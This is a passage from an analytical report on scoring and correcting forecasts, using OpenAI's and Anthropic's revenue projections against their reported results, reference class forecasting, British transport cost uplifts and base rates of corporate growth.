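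This difference caused confusion in autumn 2026. In late September, Axios and other news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $70 billion. In October, documents for OpenAI's investors showed that it had been just under $50 billion at the end of September. The two figures counted sales differently, and OpenAI had not lost any of the $20 billion between them. Investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the $70 billion included partner sales, as Anthropic's figure does. Two funds that hold chipmakers' shares still fell 2% to 3% that Thursday, as Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* reports.

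Switching between the two methods can reverse the apparent direction of a forecaster's error. Suppose someone had predicted $60 billion for the end of September, and the two methods gave actual figures of $70 billion and $50 billion. The forecast would look too low against $70 billion, with a log error of ln(70/60) = +0.15, and too high against $50 billion, with a log error of ln(50/60) = −0.18.

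Confusing gross with net revenue also distorts growth rates. In August 2026, OpenAI's reported run rate was $40 billion, which the Financial Times later found was also a gross figure, according to Asianet Newsable. An analysis for Epoch AI, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), had added it to Anthropic's $65 billion and concluded that the two companies' combined run rate had grown 3.5 times in under eight months, from $30 billion at the start of the year. If net revenue was the same share of gross in August as in September, OpenAI's run rate would have been about $29 billion, and the combined growth about 3.1 times. OpenAI's growth over the preceding year would fall from threefold to about 2.2 times. Growth was very fast on either basis, but a forecaster who extrapolated the reported figures would start too high and assume too steep a trend.

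For each forecast, a scorer should record which companies it covers, whether it predicts booked or annualized revenue, and how it treats partner sales. If the wording leaves any of this unclear, it is worth scoring the forecast on each reading to see whether it is too high on one and too low on another.

### Forecasts, targets, projections and guidance

A forecast in the strict sense is someone's best estimate of what will happen. Its only purpose is accuracy, so a scorer can treat repeated errors in one direction as evidence of bias.

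Managers use internal targets to set budgets and push the sales staff, and they may deliberately choose a number that they expect to miss half the time or more. Missing a target therefore doesn't show that their forecast was wrong. The Wall Street Journal's article on OpenAI's fourth quarter of 2026 refers both to "internal targets" and to an "internal outlook". An outlook sounds more like a best estimate, and nobody can tell how much of the shortfall was a forecasting error without knowing whether the missed figure was a target or an estimate.

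Companies make investor projections to raise money, which gives them a reason to choose high numbers. Investors also make their own projections, often by working backwards from a price. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and gross margins of 40% to 50%. A buyer at that price would have to believe these figures, but PitchBook did not predict them, so comparing them with Anthropic's 2030 results would test the valuation rather than PitchBook's judgement.

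Public guidance is what a company tells the stock market to expect. Companies have good reason to be cautious in it, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements and the share price usually falls when results fall short. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, warns that revenue may not continue to grow at all. A lawyer would want that warning included whatever the company privately expected.

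Averaging all these numbers would combine figures produced for different motives, so the resulting "bias" would not describe any one forecaster. An internal target can still help an outsider predict revenue, but only if the outsider knows how often, and by how much, the company misses such targets.

### OpenAI's record by forecast vintage

The vintage of a forecast, meaning the date it was made, matters for OpenAI because the company has repeatedly changed the year in which it expects to reach $100 billion in revenue. Internal documents from 2024 gave the year as 2029, according to The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI*. By September 2025 the company was telling investors that it could be 2028, with $200 billion following by 2030, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI projects sales of $100 billion by 2028*. Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,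 said in a podcast interview that it could be 2027. The projection for 2030 also rose, to more than $280 billion in February 2026, according to a source in Ghaffary's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026).

| Made or in force | Kind of number | Amount | Outcome so far | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Internal projection | $100 billion in 2029 | Not yet due | – |
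| September 2025 | Investor projection | $13 billion in 2025 | About $13 billion | 0 |
| September 2025 | Investor projection | $100 billion by 2028, $200 billion by 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| November 2025 | Altman's public remark | $100 billion in 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| February 2026 | Investor projection | Over $280 billion in 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Early 2026 | Internal target | First quarter of 2026, amount not public | About $5.7 billion, a miss | Negative |
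| Spring 2026 | Company target | $30 billion in 2026 | Probably $30–35 billion | 0 to +0.15 |
| November 2026 | Internal outlook | About $62 billion annualized, fourth quarter | $50 billion at the end of November | −0.22 |

All the long-range revisions were upward. A forecaster learning from good results would revise upward, but so would a company preparing to sell shares at a higher price. We can't tell which explanation is right from the revisions alone, and it is too early to check the long-range projections. The $13 billion forecast for 2025 proved accurate, but it was easy to make in September, when most of the year had passed.

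The misses are all recent. OpenAI fell short of its revenue target for the first quarter of 2026 and had earlier missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts the implied target at around $62 billion. The quarter had a month left, so the comparison is not final. The Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

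We know about these misses because insiders told reporters, who have less reason to write about targets the company met. So the public list probably makes OpenAI's internal forecasting look worse than it is.

#### Did OpenAI reach $30 billion in 2026?

OpenAI has not published its 2026 revenue, but the available figures allow a rough check. The Information reported about $5.7 billion for the first quarter, according to Augment. A run rate of $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter would mean $12.5 billion for that quarter. Those two quarters total $18.2 billion, so to reach $30 billion for the year, OpenAI would have needed another $11.8 billion from the second and third quarters, an average of $5.9 billion each.

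That is barely more than OpenAI earned in the first quarter. If revenue had not grown until October, the year's total would be $29.6 billion, almost exactly the goal. If it had grown by the same percentage every quarter, the total would be about $35 billion. The actual total is probably between these, because much of the growth came after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September.

The weakest part of this estimate is that it uses a run rate in place of booked revenue. The two have matched reasonably well before. OpenAI's run rate was just over $20 billion at the end of 2025, and four times its first-quarter revenue is $22.8 billion. But if fourth-quarter revenue was 10% below the run rate, the lowest estimate would drop to $28.3 billion. So OpenAI probably reached its goal, although it missed quarterly targets.

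#### One outcome against three vintages

The same revenue can beat an older forecast and miss a newer one. The dates by which OpenAI has forecast $100 billion in annual revenue are still in the future, but each implies a level of revenue for the years before it. Revenue was about $13 billion in 2025. Reaching $100 billion in 2029 at a constant growth rate requires growth of 67% a year, which implies about $22 billion in 2026, and an earlier date implies more for that year.

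| Year for $100 billion | When OpenAI gave it | Implied revenue in 2026 | Log error if 2026 comes to $30 billion | Log error if it comes to $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2024 | $22 billion | +0.33 | +0.48 |
| 2028 | September 2025 | $26 billion | +0.16 | +0.31 |
| 2027 | November 2025 | $36 billion | −0.18 | −0.03 |

Revenue of anywhere from $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026 is ahead of the two older paths and behind the newest. It is therefore true both that OpenAI is behind its chief executive's forecast and that it is ahead of the plan in the 2024 documents, on which some investors bought shares. The table cannot prove that any of the three forecasts was wrong, because OpenAI did not publish these paths and would have had a lower number in mind for 2026 if it expected growth to speed up later. But the table does show that the result depends on which forecast is used, and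 critics will tend to choose the latest target and supporters the oldest. A scorer therefore needs a rule for choosing, such as always using the forecast made a year before the period began.

Altman's remark about 2027 also shows how much it matters whether a forecast refers to run rate or booked revenue. If he meant run rate, OpenAI has to double its November 2026 figure by the end of 2027. If he meant booked revenue, and the run rate is still $50 billion at the start of 2027, the run rate has to reach about 3.5 times that, or roughly $176 billion, by the end of the year.

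### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's history is easier to check because the company has filed accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, is dated 26 October, and an amended version a week later added third-quarter results. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025.

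Subtracting the revenue totals for shorter periods from those for longer ones gives revenue for each quarter. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) has the 2025 figures needed for this. The last column of the table shows the factor by which revenue would multiply if it grew at that quarter's rate for four quarters.

| Quarter | Booked revenue | Four times the quarter | Growth on previous quarter | Yearly multiple at that rate |
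|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | 48% | 4.7 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | 132% | 29 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | 144% | 36 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 47% | 4.6 |

The series can also be used to check the run rates that circulated before the prospectus. InterCapital reports run rates of $9 billion for the end of 2025, $30 billion for early in the second quarter of 2026 and $47 billion for late May. Each fits the revenue booked in the surrounding months, so Anthropic's run rates seem to have described its sales fairly under its own gross accounting.

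Anthropic's forecasts for 2026 were too low. In December 2025, Patria.cz, a Czech financial site, relayed a Financial Times report that the company aimed to "more than double" its yearly revenue to about $26 billion. Booked revenue would have had to rise almost sixfold to reach that figure, so the target was probably a run rate. Measured against booked revenue, which reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the log error is at least ln(33.2/26) = +0.24, with a quarter still to come. Measured against the run rate, which passed $26 billion in spring and was about $65 billion at the end of July, the log error is +0.92.

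The company's shorter-range forecast was much more accurate. It projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment, and actual revenue was $11.56 billion, a log error of +0.06.

#### Tenfold growth and "80-fold" growth

Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth. Clubic's *It surprised us* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this with growth at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. InterCapital wrongly reports that the business grew 80-fold "in the first quarter alone", which would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion in three months. The run rate roughly tripled that quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would give 81-fold growth, which is presumably where the 80-fold figure comes from.

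The plan was much too low for the spring but may turn out about right for the year. A plan for a year should be compared with a year's growth, and the very fast growth lasted only about two quarters, so saying the plan was too low by a factor of eight overstates its error. If fourth-quarter revenue merely equals that of the third, Anthropic will book about $50 billion in 2026, 11 times its 2025 revenue. Tenfold growth in the run rate would mean reaching about $90 billion by the end of December. The blog thezvi quotes a commentator who had bet against this and considered his money lost, but who thought after the slow third quarter that he had perhaps a 30% chance of winning.

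#### Which company is larger?

In December 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that perhaps the most likely outcome was that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. By each company's own accounting, he was right. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue corresponds to $68 billion a year, while OpenAI's run rate was just under $50 billion at the end of September. With gross accounting for both companies, OpenAI's figure was near $70 billion, about level with Anthropic's. OpenAI's growth then stopped for two months, which makes it more likely that Anthropic was ahead on both measures by December, but Anthropic's sales for those months are not public.

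### Outside forecasters

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, whose benchmark forecasts came close to the results for 2025, also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, so they underestimated revenue even though they were unusually bullish about AI. The log error is +0.64, more than twice the size of the error in the survey's worst benchmark forecast.

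Misreading the question explains little of why the forecasts were low. Epoch AI considered whether people had given revenue for the whole year, which would be lower than annualized revenue. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. The survey also gave a starting figure in annualized terms, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth factor would have gotten an annualized figure.

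A better explanation is that the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent forecast 3.4 times the survey's figure, while actual revenue grew to about 4.8 times the correct one. In logarithms, the total error was 0.64, of which the outdated figure accounts for ln(6.4/4.7) = 0.31 and the underestimate of growth for 0.33. If respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the survey's figure, an up-to-date figure would have removed nearly half the error.

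Epoch AI attributes more of the error to respondents underestimating growth. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. On both accounts, the forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure.

The next forecast needs an up-to-date starting figure, and the forecaster's judgement about growth may then need only a small change. Also raising the final forecast by the full 0.64 would correct twice for the outdated figure.

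### Unprecedented growth and the slowdown of late 2026

You and Bye argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size in history, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. The two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and was growing faster still in early 2026. A forecast based on the usual rule that growth slows as a company gets larger would have been too low two years running.

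One explanation is that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, became good enough for widespread use at the end of 2025. You and Bye compare this to the launch of ChatGPT, which raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, before growth fell to threefold in 2024. If the comparison holds, the surge in growth in early 2026 should also fade once most of the likely customers have signed up. Another view is that growth can continue for as long as the models improve, because each improvement opens a new market. Revenue data up to August 2026 are consistent with both views.

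Results since then suggest a slowdown. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It added $5.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or November. In August, You and Bye had already noticed signs of a slowdown. The combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, though they warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain for precise calculations.

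But these numbers are slow only compared with the preceding six months. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6 times in a year, and it nearly matches Anthropic's growth in the last quarter of 2025, when the company was about an eighth of its mid-2026 size. Even after the stall, OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was up to two and a half times what it had been eleven months earlier. Using each company's own accounting, their combined run rate grew about fourfold in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The slowdown is evidence against the idea that the pace of early 2026 would last, but much weaker evidence that the market is close to saturation.

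Some of the slowdown may also come from customers moving between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter while OpenAI's accelerated, and thezvi attributes Anthropic's weak quarter partly to models that users liked less than the competition's. He expected a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, to bring a recovery in the fourth quarter, which is when OpenAI stalled. If sales lost by one company often go to the other, their combined revenue is easier to predict than either company's alone, so a forecast for one company needs a wider range than a forecast for both. This matters to a lender because a borrower that loses its customers may be unable to repay its loan even if the market is growing.

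Anthropic's revenue has some weaknesses. The company's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint suggests that these customers probably include rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. If Anthropic enforces its terms, it will lose some of those sales.

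The prospectus also states that the company does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period in 2025, and another 13-fold increase would bring it to $434 billion in the first nine months of 2027. Almost anyone would expect slower growth than that, including people who think Anthropic's revenue will triple, so the statement is hardly a forecast of trouble.

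Longer projections are harder to judge from the current run rate. Morningstar's article says Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion was a third of what the company had projected for 2028, and infers that Anthropic is probably on track. The run rate would still have to triple to meet that projection, and the third quarter's results are the first sign of how quickly the growth rate can change.

These records are too few and too similar to yield a general correction for AI revenue forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products in the same boom, so their records are not independent, and they are the two most successful companies devoted to developing AI models. In August 2026, You and Bye could find no other such company with a last reported run rate of at least $1 billion. Many other developers presumably made ambitious projections too, but few people have gone back to check them. A bank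 that raised every AI start-up's forecast because Anthropic's was too low would be applying a correction based on an unusually successful company to borrowers that mostly won't be as successful.

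## Using the outcomes of similar cases

The records of two AI companies cannot provide a general correction, but a forecaster can also learn from other firms and projects. The formal method is reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, collects their outcomes, judges where the new case falls among them and moves the estimate toward those outcomes. The arithmetic is quick, but choosing the class is much harder. Changing the class can move the estimate of OpenAI's 2030 revenue from $64 billion to $280 billion.

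### The four steps

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher forecasting the sales of a new novel. The publisher could compare it with the author's earlier books, with books on the same topic, or with hardback novels in general. The author's earlier books are the most similar, but there are few of them, and the new one may well sell outside their range. Hardback novels are plentiful but too varied. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) describes another compromise, proposed by Dan Lovallo and two colleagues, which is to keep the large class but give more weight to the cases most like the new one.

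The next step is to collect the outcomes, especially their average and spread. The list must include the failures, which people tend to forget. Mauboussin and colleagues' data on company results include companies that no longer exist, most of which an investor would miss when listing firms from memory.

To place the new case among similar ones, the forecaster estimates its outcome from its details and then asks how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. The correlation r measures this, from 0 if the estimates predict nothing to 1 if they predict perfectly. A publisher with no records can estimate how often he would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If that share is p, r is roughly 2p − 1, so being right 80% of the time gives 0.6 and tossing a coin gives 0. Kahneman and Tversky warn that people overestimate how well they predict, because they remember the times when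 a strong first impression proved right.

The last step applies the correction:

adjusted estimate = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

If the publisher expects 12,000 sales, similar books average 4,000 and r is 0.6, the adjusted estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The rule also raises low forecasts, so an estimate of 1,000 sales would become 2,200. This makes it safer than a routine markdown when nobody knows whether the forecast is too high or too low.

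The rule assumes that the intuitive estimates are about as spread out as the outcomes. If they aren't, the multiplier should be r times the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by that of the estimates. For a publisher whose guesses vary twice as widely as actual sales, the multiplier drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and an estimate of 12,000 copies is corrected to 6,400. Kahneman and Tversky suggest checking the assumption by asking what share of manuscripts would have impressed the publisher more than this one, and what share of books sold more copies than he estimated for it. If the two shares are about equal, the simple rule is good enough.

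The class also supplies a range. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for the new case should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class. If r is 0.4, the range is 92% as wide, so a forecaster with some skill should still be nearly as uncertain as someone who knows only the class. Kahneman and Tversky report that many of their students found this hard to believe.

### Uplifts in British transport appraisal

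Flyvbjerg's version of the method uses errors in past forecasts. The analyst takes completed projects of one type, calculates the percentage by which each ran over its estimated cost, and sorts these overruns from smallest to largest. A planner who accepts an even chance of going over budget raises the new estimate by the median overrun. A planner who accepts only a one-in-five chance raises it by the overrun at the 80th percentile. The percentage added is called the uplift. The calculation doesn't use r, because the planner treats the new project as an ordinary member of its class.

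British transport planners adopted the method through guidance by Flyvbjerg (2004). The figures below come from the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). They measure overruns against the estimate in the full business case, the last of three approval stages.

| Type of project | Number of projects | Median cost overrun | 80th-percentile cost overrun |
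|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 50% |

A railway with an estimated cost of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £119 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £160 million for a four-in-five chance. A single average can mislead, because the typical project in the IT row kept to its budget but a fifth ran over by 50% or more. The estimates exclude any allowance for risk, so adding the uplift to a budget that already includes a risk allowance counts the same risk twice.

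Forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue often assume that AI companies' data centres, which are large construction projects, will open on time. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) cites a database of 16,000 projects that Flyvbjerg assembled. Just under half came in on budget, and 8.5% were on budget and on time. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Data centres may do better because their builders are turning to modular designs, which tend to succeed more often than one-off designs.

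The UK Treasury's current *Green Book* (2026) requires officials to adjust explicitly for optimism at the start of an appraisal, by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering those of benefits. They should base the size of each adjustment on the average error in past forecasts by their own organisation or similar ones. If they have no such data, they can use the generic percentages in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*. As they identify particular risks and pay to prevent them, they should reduce the adjustment in proportion.

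The Green Book's rules on optimism come close to describing reference class forecasting but do not name it. Its advice on uncertainty comes even closer, suggesting that a cautious cost for a new road can be found by ranking comparable roads from cheapest to most expensive and taking the cost at the 90th percentile. The UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* was more specific. In mid-2024, it required transport officials to take an outside view and gave reference class forecasting as an example of how to do so.

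All these rules are written for forecasters who are too optimistic. If a department applied the Green Book's procedure to forecasts of AI benchmarks, it would find that most past forecasts had been too low, so it would have to ignore the instruction to lower its estimate of the benefits.

### Does the method improve forecasts?

The 2020 review for the UK government lists several studies that support reference class forecasting. For 420 building projects in Turkey, it gave more accurate cost estimates than conventional methods, particularly in the early stages. It also produced a more reliable estimate for the Bujagali hydropower dam. In two studies of British offshore wind farms, one covering nine farms and the other ten, it raised the chance of finishing on time and on budget.

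The wind-farm result is weaker than it sounds, because a bigger budget is easier to stay within, whatever method produced it. A test of accuracy also has to penalise estimates that are too high. The review also came from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that supplies reference-class data, including most of the data behind the uplifts. The review nonetheless acknowledges that the method beats others only if there are enough past projects, and they are large enough and similar to the new one. It also says that the best forecasts combine the reference class with a detailed estimate, and suggests that 20 to 30 past projects are enough to be useful.

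There is better evidence that looking at similar cases changes people's forecasts than that it makes them more accurate. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lovallo's team asked private equity investors for the expected return on a current deal, and then for the returns on two similar past deals. The investors expected an average of almost 30% from the current deal, compared with close to 20% for the past deals, and none expected less from the current deal than from the past ones. When allowed to revise, over 80% of those who had expected more from the current deal lowered their forecasts. But the team didn't track how the deals turned out, so we don't know whether the lower forecasts were more accurate.

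There are often few closely similar cases to use. The 2020 review covered 117 bridges and tunnels from around the world, with a median overrun of 20%, but the six British ones had a median of 51%. A British planner could defend either number, because six projects are too few to show that overruns are larger in Britain, and the worldwide figure may leave out something about Britain that matters.

A large uplift may also be unfair to well-prepared projects. In 2017 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries told Britain's National Infrastructure Commission that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects (TransportXtra, *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*, 2017). A rail study published by the UK government recommended that planners ideally use uplifts only in the early stages and later replace them with a detailed assessment of each risk. The government's covering note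 adds that rail costs had escalated by only 7% on average with the uplifts and contingencies already in use. Planners who added another uplift because of the large raw overruns would have overcorrected.

Uplifts can also become spending targets. A manager who knows that £160 million is available has less reason to finish the railway for £119 million. If costs rise to fill the budget, the next analyst will find larger overruns and recommend a larger uplift. To guard against this, the organisation normally holds the contingency money as a reserve outside the project under the Green Book. Investors in start-ups have no such protection. If they halve every revenue projection, start-ups will soon double their projections to compensate.

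### Forecasts and base rates of company growth

Stock analysts have published long-term growth forecasts for decades, so researchers can check many of them against outcomes. Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok did this in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003). The median forecast was earnings growth of about 14.5% a year over five years, but the median outcome was about 9%. The forecasts were also poor at identifying the firms that would grow fastest, so r was low. Past earnings growth was little help in predicting future growth either, because firms sustained their growth hardly more often than they would by chance.

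Pedro Bordalo and three co-authors offered an explanation in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019). Fast-growing firms are more likely than others to become the next Google, so analysts are right to expect more of them. But analysts exaggerate this small probability, then lower their forecasts when the growth fades. Both papers are about profits, which are more erratic than sales, so a higher r may be appropriate for sales forecasts.

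Mauboussin and Callahan measured how fast US public companies' sales grew over five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. They first compared this record with OpenAI's plan to grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, which requires growth of 108% a year. Firms that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales grew by 7.0% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and none reached 108%. OpenAI also projected $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 72.7% a year from 2025. None of the almost 3,700 five-year periods for firms that started with $10 billion to $15 billion in sales reached that rate.

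An outcome with a count of zero can still have a small probability, and a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of observations. For the 18,897 periods in the $2 billion to $5 billion class, this is 0.016%. But those periods come from only 2,229 companies, and successive periods for one company are far from independent. Counting each company once raises the limit to 0.13%. Mauboussin and Callahan also calculate that OpenAI's plan was about 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, but they caution that extreme growth is more common than a bell curve implies. About one firm in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year, which would practically never happen if growth followed a bell curve.

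Anthropic shows how quickly a rare company can outgrow such a class. Its revenue probably rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to about $50 billion in 2026. At 60% growth a year, it would have taken until 2030 to reach $48 billion, so Anthropic could stop growing for four years and still finish among the fastest growers in the record. Its gross accounting makes the comparison slightly too favorable, but no plausible accounting change would make it a typical member of the class.

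Mauboussin and Callahan accept that new information should move a forecast away from the base rate. In OpenAI's favour, they mention ChatGPT's rapid adoption and OpenAI's revenue growth of about 250% in 2025. Their follow-up, Counterpoint Global's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), addresses questions about the right reference class and about groundbreaking technologies. According to Morgan Stanley's summary, nothing in the historical record proves that OpenAI's projected growth is unachievable. But there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, and most of the fastest-growing companies achieved their growth by buying other companies. Leaving out acquisitions would make the base rate for growth like OpenAI's even lower.

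### A worked example: OpenAI's revenue in 2030

OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, and its later projection for 2030 was $280 billion. Reaching that would require growth of (280/13)^(1/5) − 1, or about 85% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable firms grew by 20% a year on average and that r is 0.4, the value for someone who can pick the faster-growing of two firms 70% of the time. The corrected growth rate is then 20% + 0.4 × (85% − 20%) = 46%. At that rate, revenue would reach about $86 billion in 2030, less than a third of the projection.

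The corrected forecast already looks far too low for 2026, its first year. Growth of 46% implies revenue of $19 billion that year, but OpenAI probably booked between $30 billion and $35 billion, a log error of +0.46 to +0.61. The forecast of $86 billion for 2030 could still be right, but growth would have to drop to between 25% and 30% a year from 2027. Most firms of this size grow much more slowly than that.

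The forecaster should therefore redo the calculation from 2026. Reaching $280 billion from there takes growth of 68% to 75% a year. With the same class mean and the same r, the corrected rate is 39% to 42%. That puts 2030 revenue at $122 billion to $132 billion, about 50% higher than the estimate made with one less year of data.

Changing the class has a similar effect. The table keeps the original starting point of $13 billion and an r of 0.4.

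| Reference class | Growth of the class | Corrected growth | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public companies starting with sales of $8–12 billion | 5.7% | 37% | $64 billion |
| Illustrative class | 20% | 46% | $86 billion |
| Seven US firms that went from about $10 billion to $100 billion | 30% | 52% | $105 billion |
| ByteDance alone | 58.5% | 69% | $180 billion |
| Only firms that grew by 85% a year | 85% | 85% | $280 billion |

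Mauboussin and Callahan measured the 5.7% average, so the illustrative 20% was generous. The seven firms come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Their median growth rate was about 30% a year. Tesla and Meta were the fastest of the seven, at seven years each. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is not among the seven and took five years.

Firms chosen because they grew tenfold can't show how likely tenfold growth is, because the sample leaves out every firm that reached $10 billion and then stalled. In the last row, the formula returns OpenAI's projection whatever the value of r. The row is also hypothetical, because Mauboussin and Callahan found no firm of this size that had grown that fast for five years.

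A fairer way to find firms that "grew as fast" is to select them by their growth before the forecast. Epoch AI found four US companies that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in revenue in three years: Google, Uber, Moderna and Cheniere Energy. Google passed $100 billion ten years after reaching about $10 billion, but none of the others had passed $40 billion when Epoch AI wrote. A second group is firms that more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion, as OpenAI probably did in 2026. Nvidia did so twice. Gilead Sciences and Cheniere each did so once, and their revenue then levelled off and fell over the next two years. Both groups are tiny, and they may be incomplete because Epoch AI found them partly by asking chatbots. Still, they suggest that stagnation is a real possibility, which cannot be seen from the class of seven winners.

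The other choices matter nearly as much. With the illustrative class mean, an r of 0.2 gives $54 billion and an r of 0.6 gives $132 billion. Applying the rule to 2030 revenue instead of the growth rate raises the answer. A firm growing by 20% a year would reach $32 billion, and 32 + 0.4 × (280 − 32) is $131 billion, compared with $86 billion when the rule is applied to the growth rate. Neither version is uniquely correct, so a forecaster should consistently use the unit in which past forecasts were checked.

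### When no class fits

A reference class is unsuitable if the new case has already done something that no member ever did, or if the forecaster chose the members for their outcomes. A forecaster can use a class with far fewer than 20 members to identify possible outcomes, but not to estimate r or a reliable percentile. By these standards, large public companies are a poor class for Anthropic after 2026 and a doubtful one for OpenAI, though they are still a useful warning that very fast growth usually ends.

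Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to change what the forecast measures. The costs of two new technologies may be too different to compare, but the percentage by which each ran over budget depends on how realistic the planning was, which is easier to compare. For AI revenue, the equivalent would be actual revenue divided by projected revenue, for many companies that made five-year projections while raising money. These companies would include the AI developers that failed, and an investor could use the ratios to judge how far to trust a new projection. No one seems to have published such ratios for AI companies, though a large investor could calculate them from its own files.

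The same method helps with benchmarks. Scores on different tests aren't comparable, but the share of the remaining gap to 100% that AI closes in a year might be. On four of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the best systems closed 22%, 33%, 64% and 72% of the gap during 2025, an average of 48%. For a new benchmark on which the best score is 30%, the average rate implies a score of about 63% a year later, and the slowest and fastest rates imply 45% and 81%. Four tests from one exceptional year are a small sample, and the range is correspondingly wide. It is still a better starting point than judging how hard the questions look, which misled several respondents about Cybench.

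If several classes are defensible, the forecaster should calculate the answer for each and report the spread, because an average would hide how much the answer depends on the choice of class. For OpenAI in 2030, calculating from the 2025 starting point, the broad class of large firms gives $64 billion and the seven winners give $105 billion. Both are far below $280 billion, which is useful to know even if neither class is right.

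Rough limits can help when reference classes do not. You and Bye calculate that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years. Either growth slows within that time or the economy changes radically. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated a limit for OpenAI alone. If near-term AI made all work that can be done remotely 10% more productive, and OpenAI captured a tenth of the value, its revenue would be around $220 billion a year. Epoch AI admits that the inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows what someone forecasting $280 billion has to assume about productivity or market share.

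There is no class of completed cases for general AI. Kahneman and Tversky treated the date of a cure for leukaemia as a similar question, on which experts have to rely on the details of the case. Past predictions of human-level AI cannot serve as the missing class, because failed predictions do not show how long, on average, something that has not happened will take. A forecaster can still use classes for parts of the question, such as how late big data centres open, but should keep the overall range much wider than any of those parts would suggest.

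## Extrapolating a trend with a range that is wide enough

When no reference class fits, a forecaster can still extend the quantity's own past trend. The forecaster can also use the trend's history to judge how wide the range should be, because a quantity whose growth has varied a lot will probably keep varying. For AI capabilities, the range is very wide. METR's data imply that the tasks AI systems can complete will become either 13 or 295 times longer in two years, depending on the year the trend line starts.

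### How a trend's history sets the range

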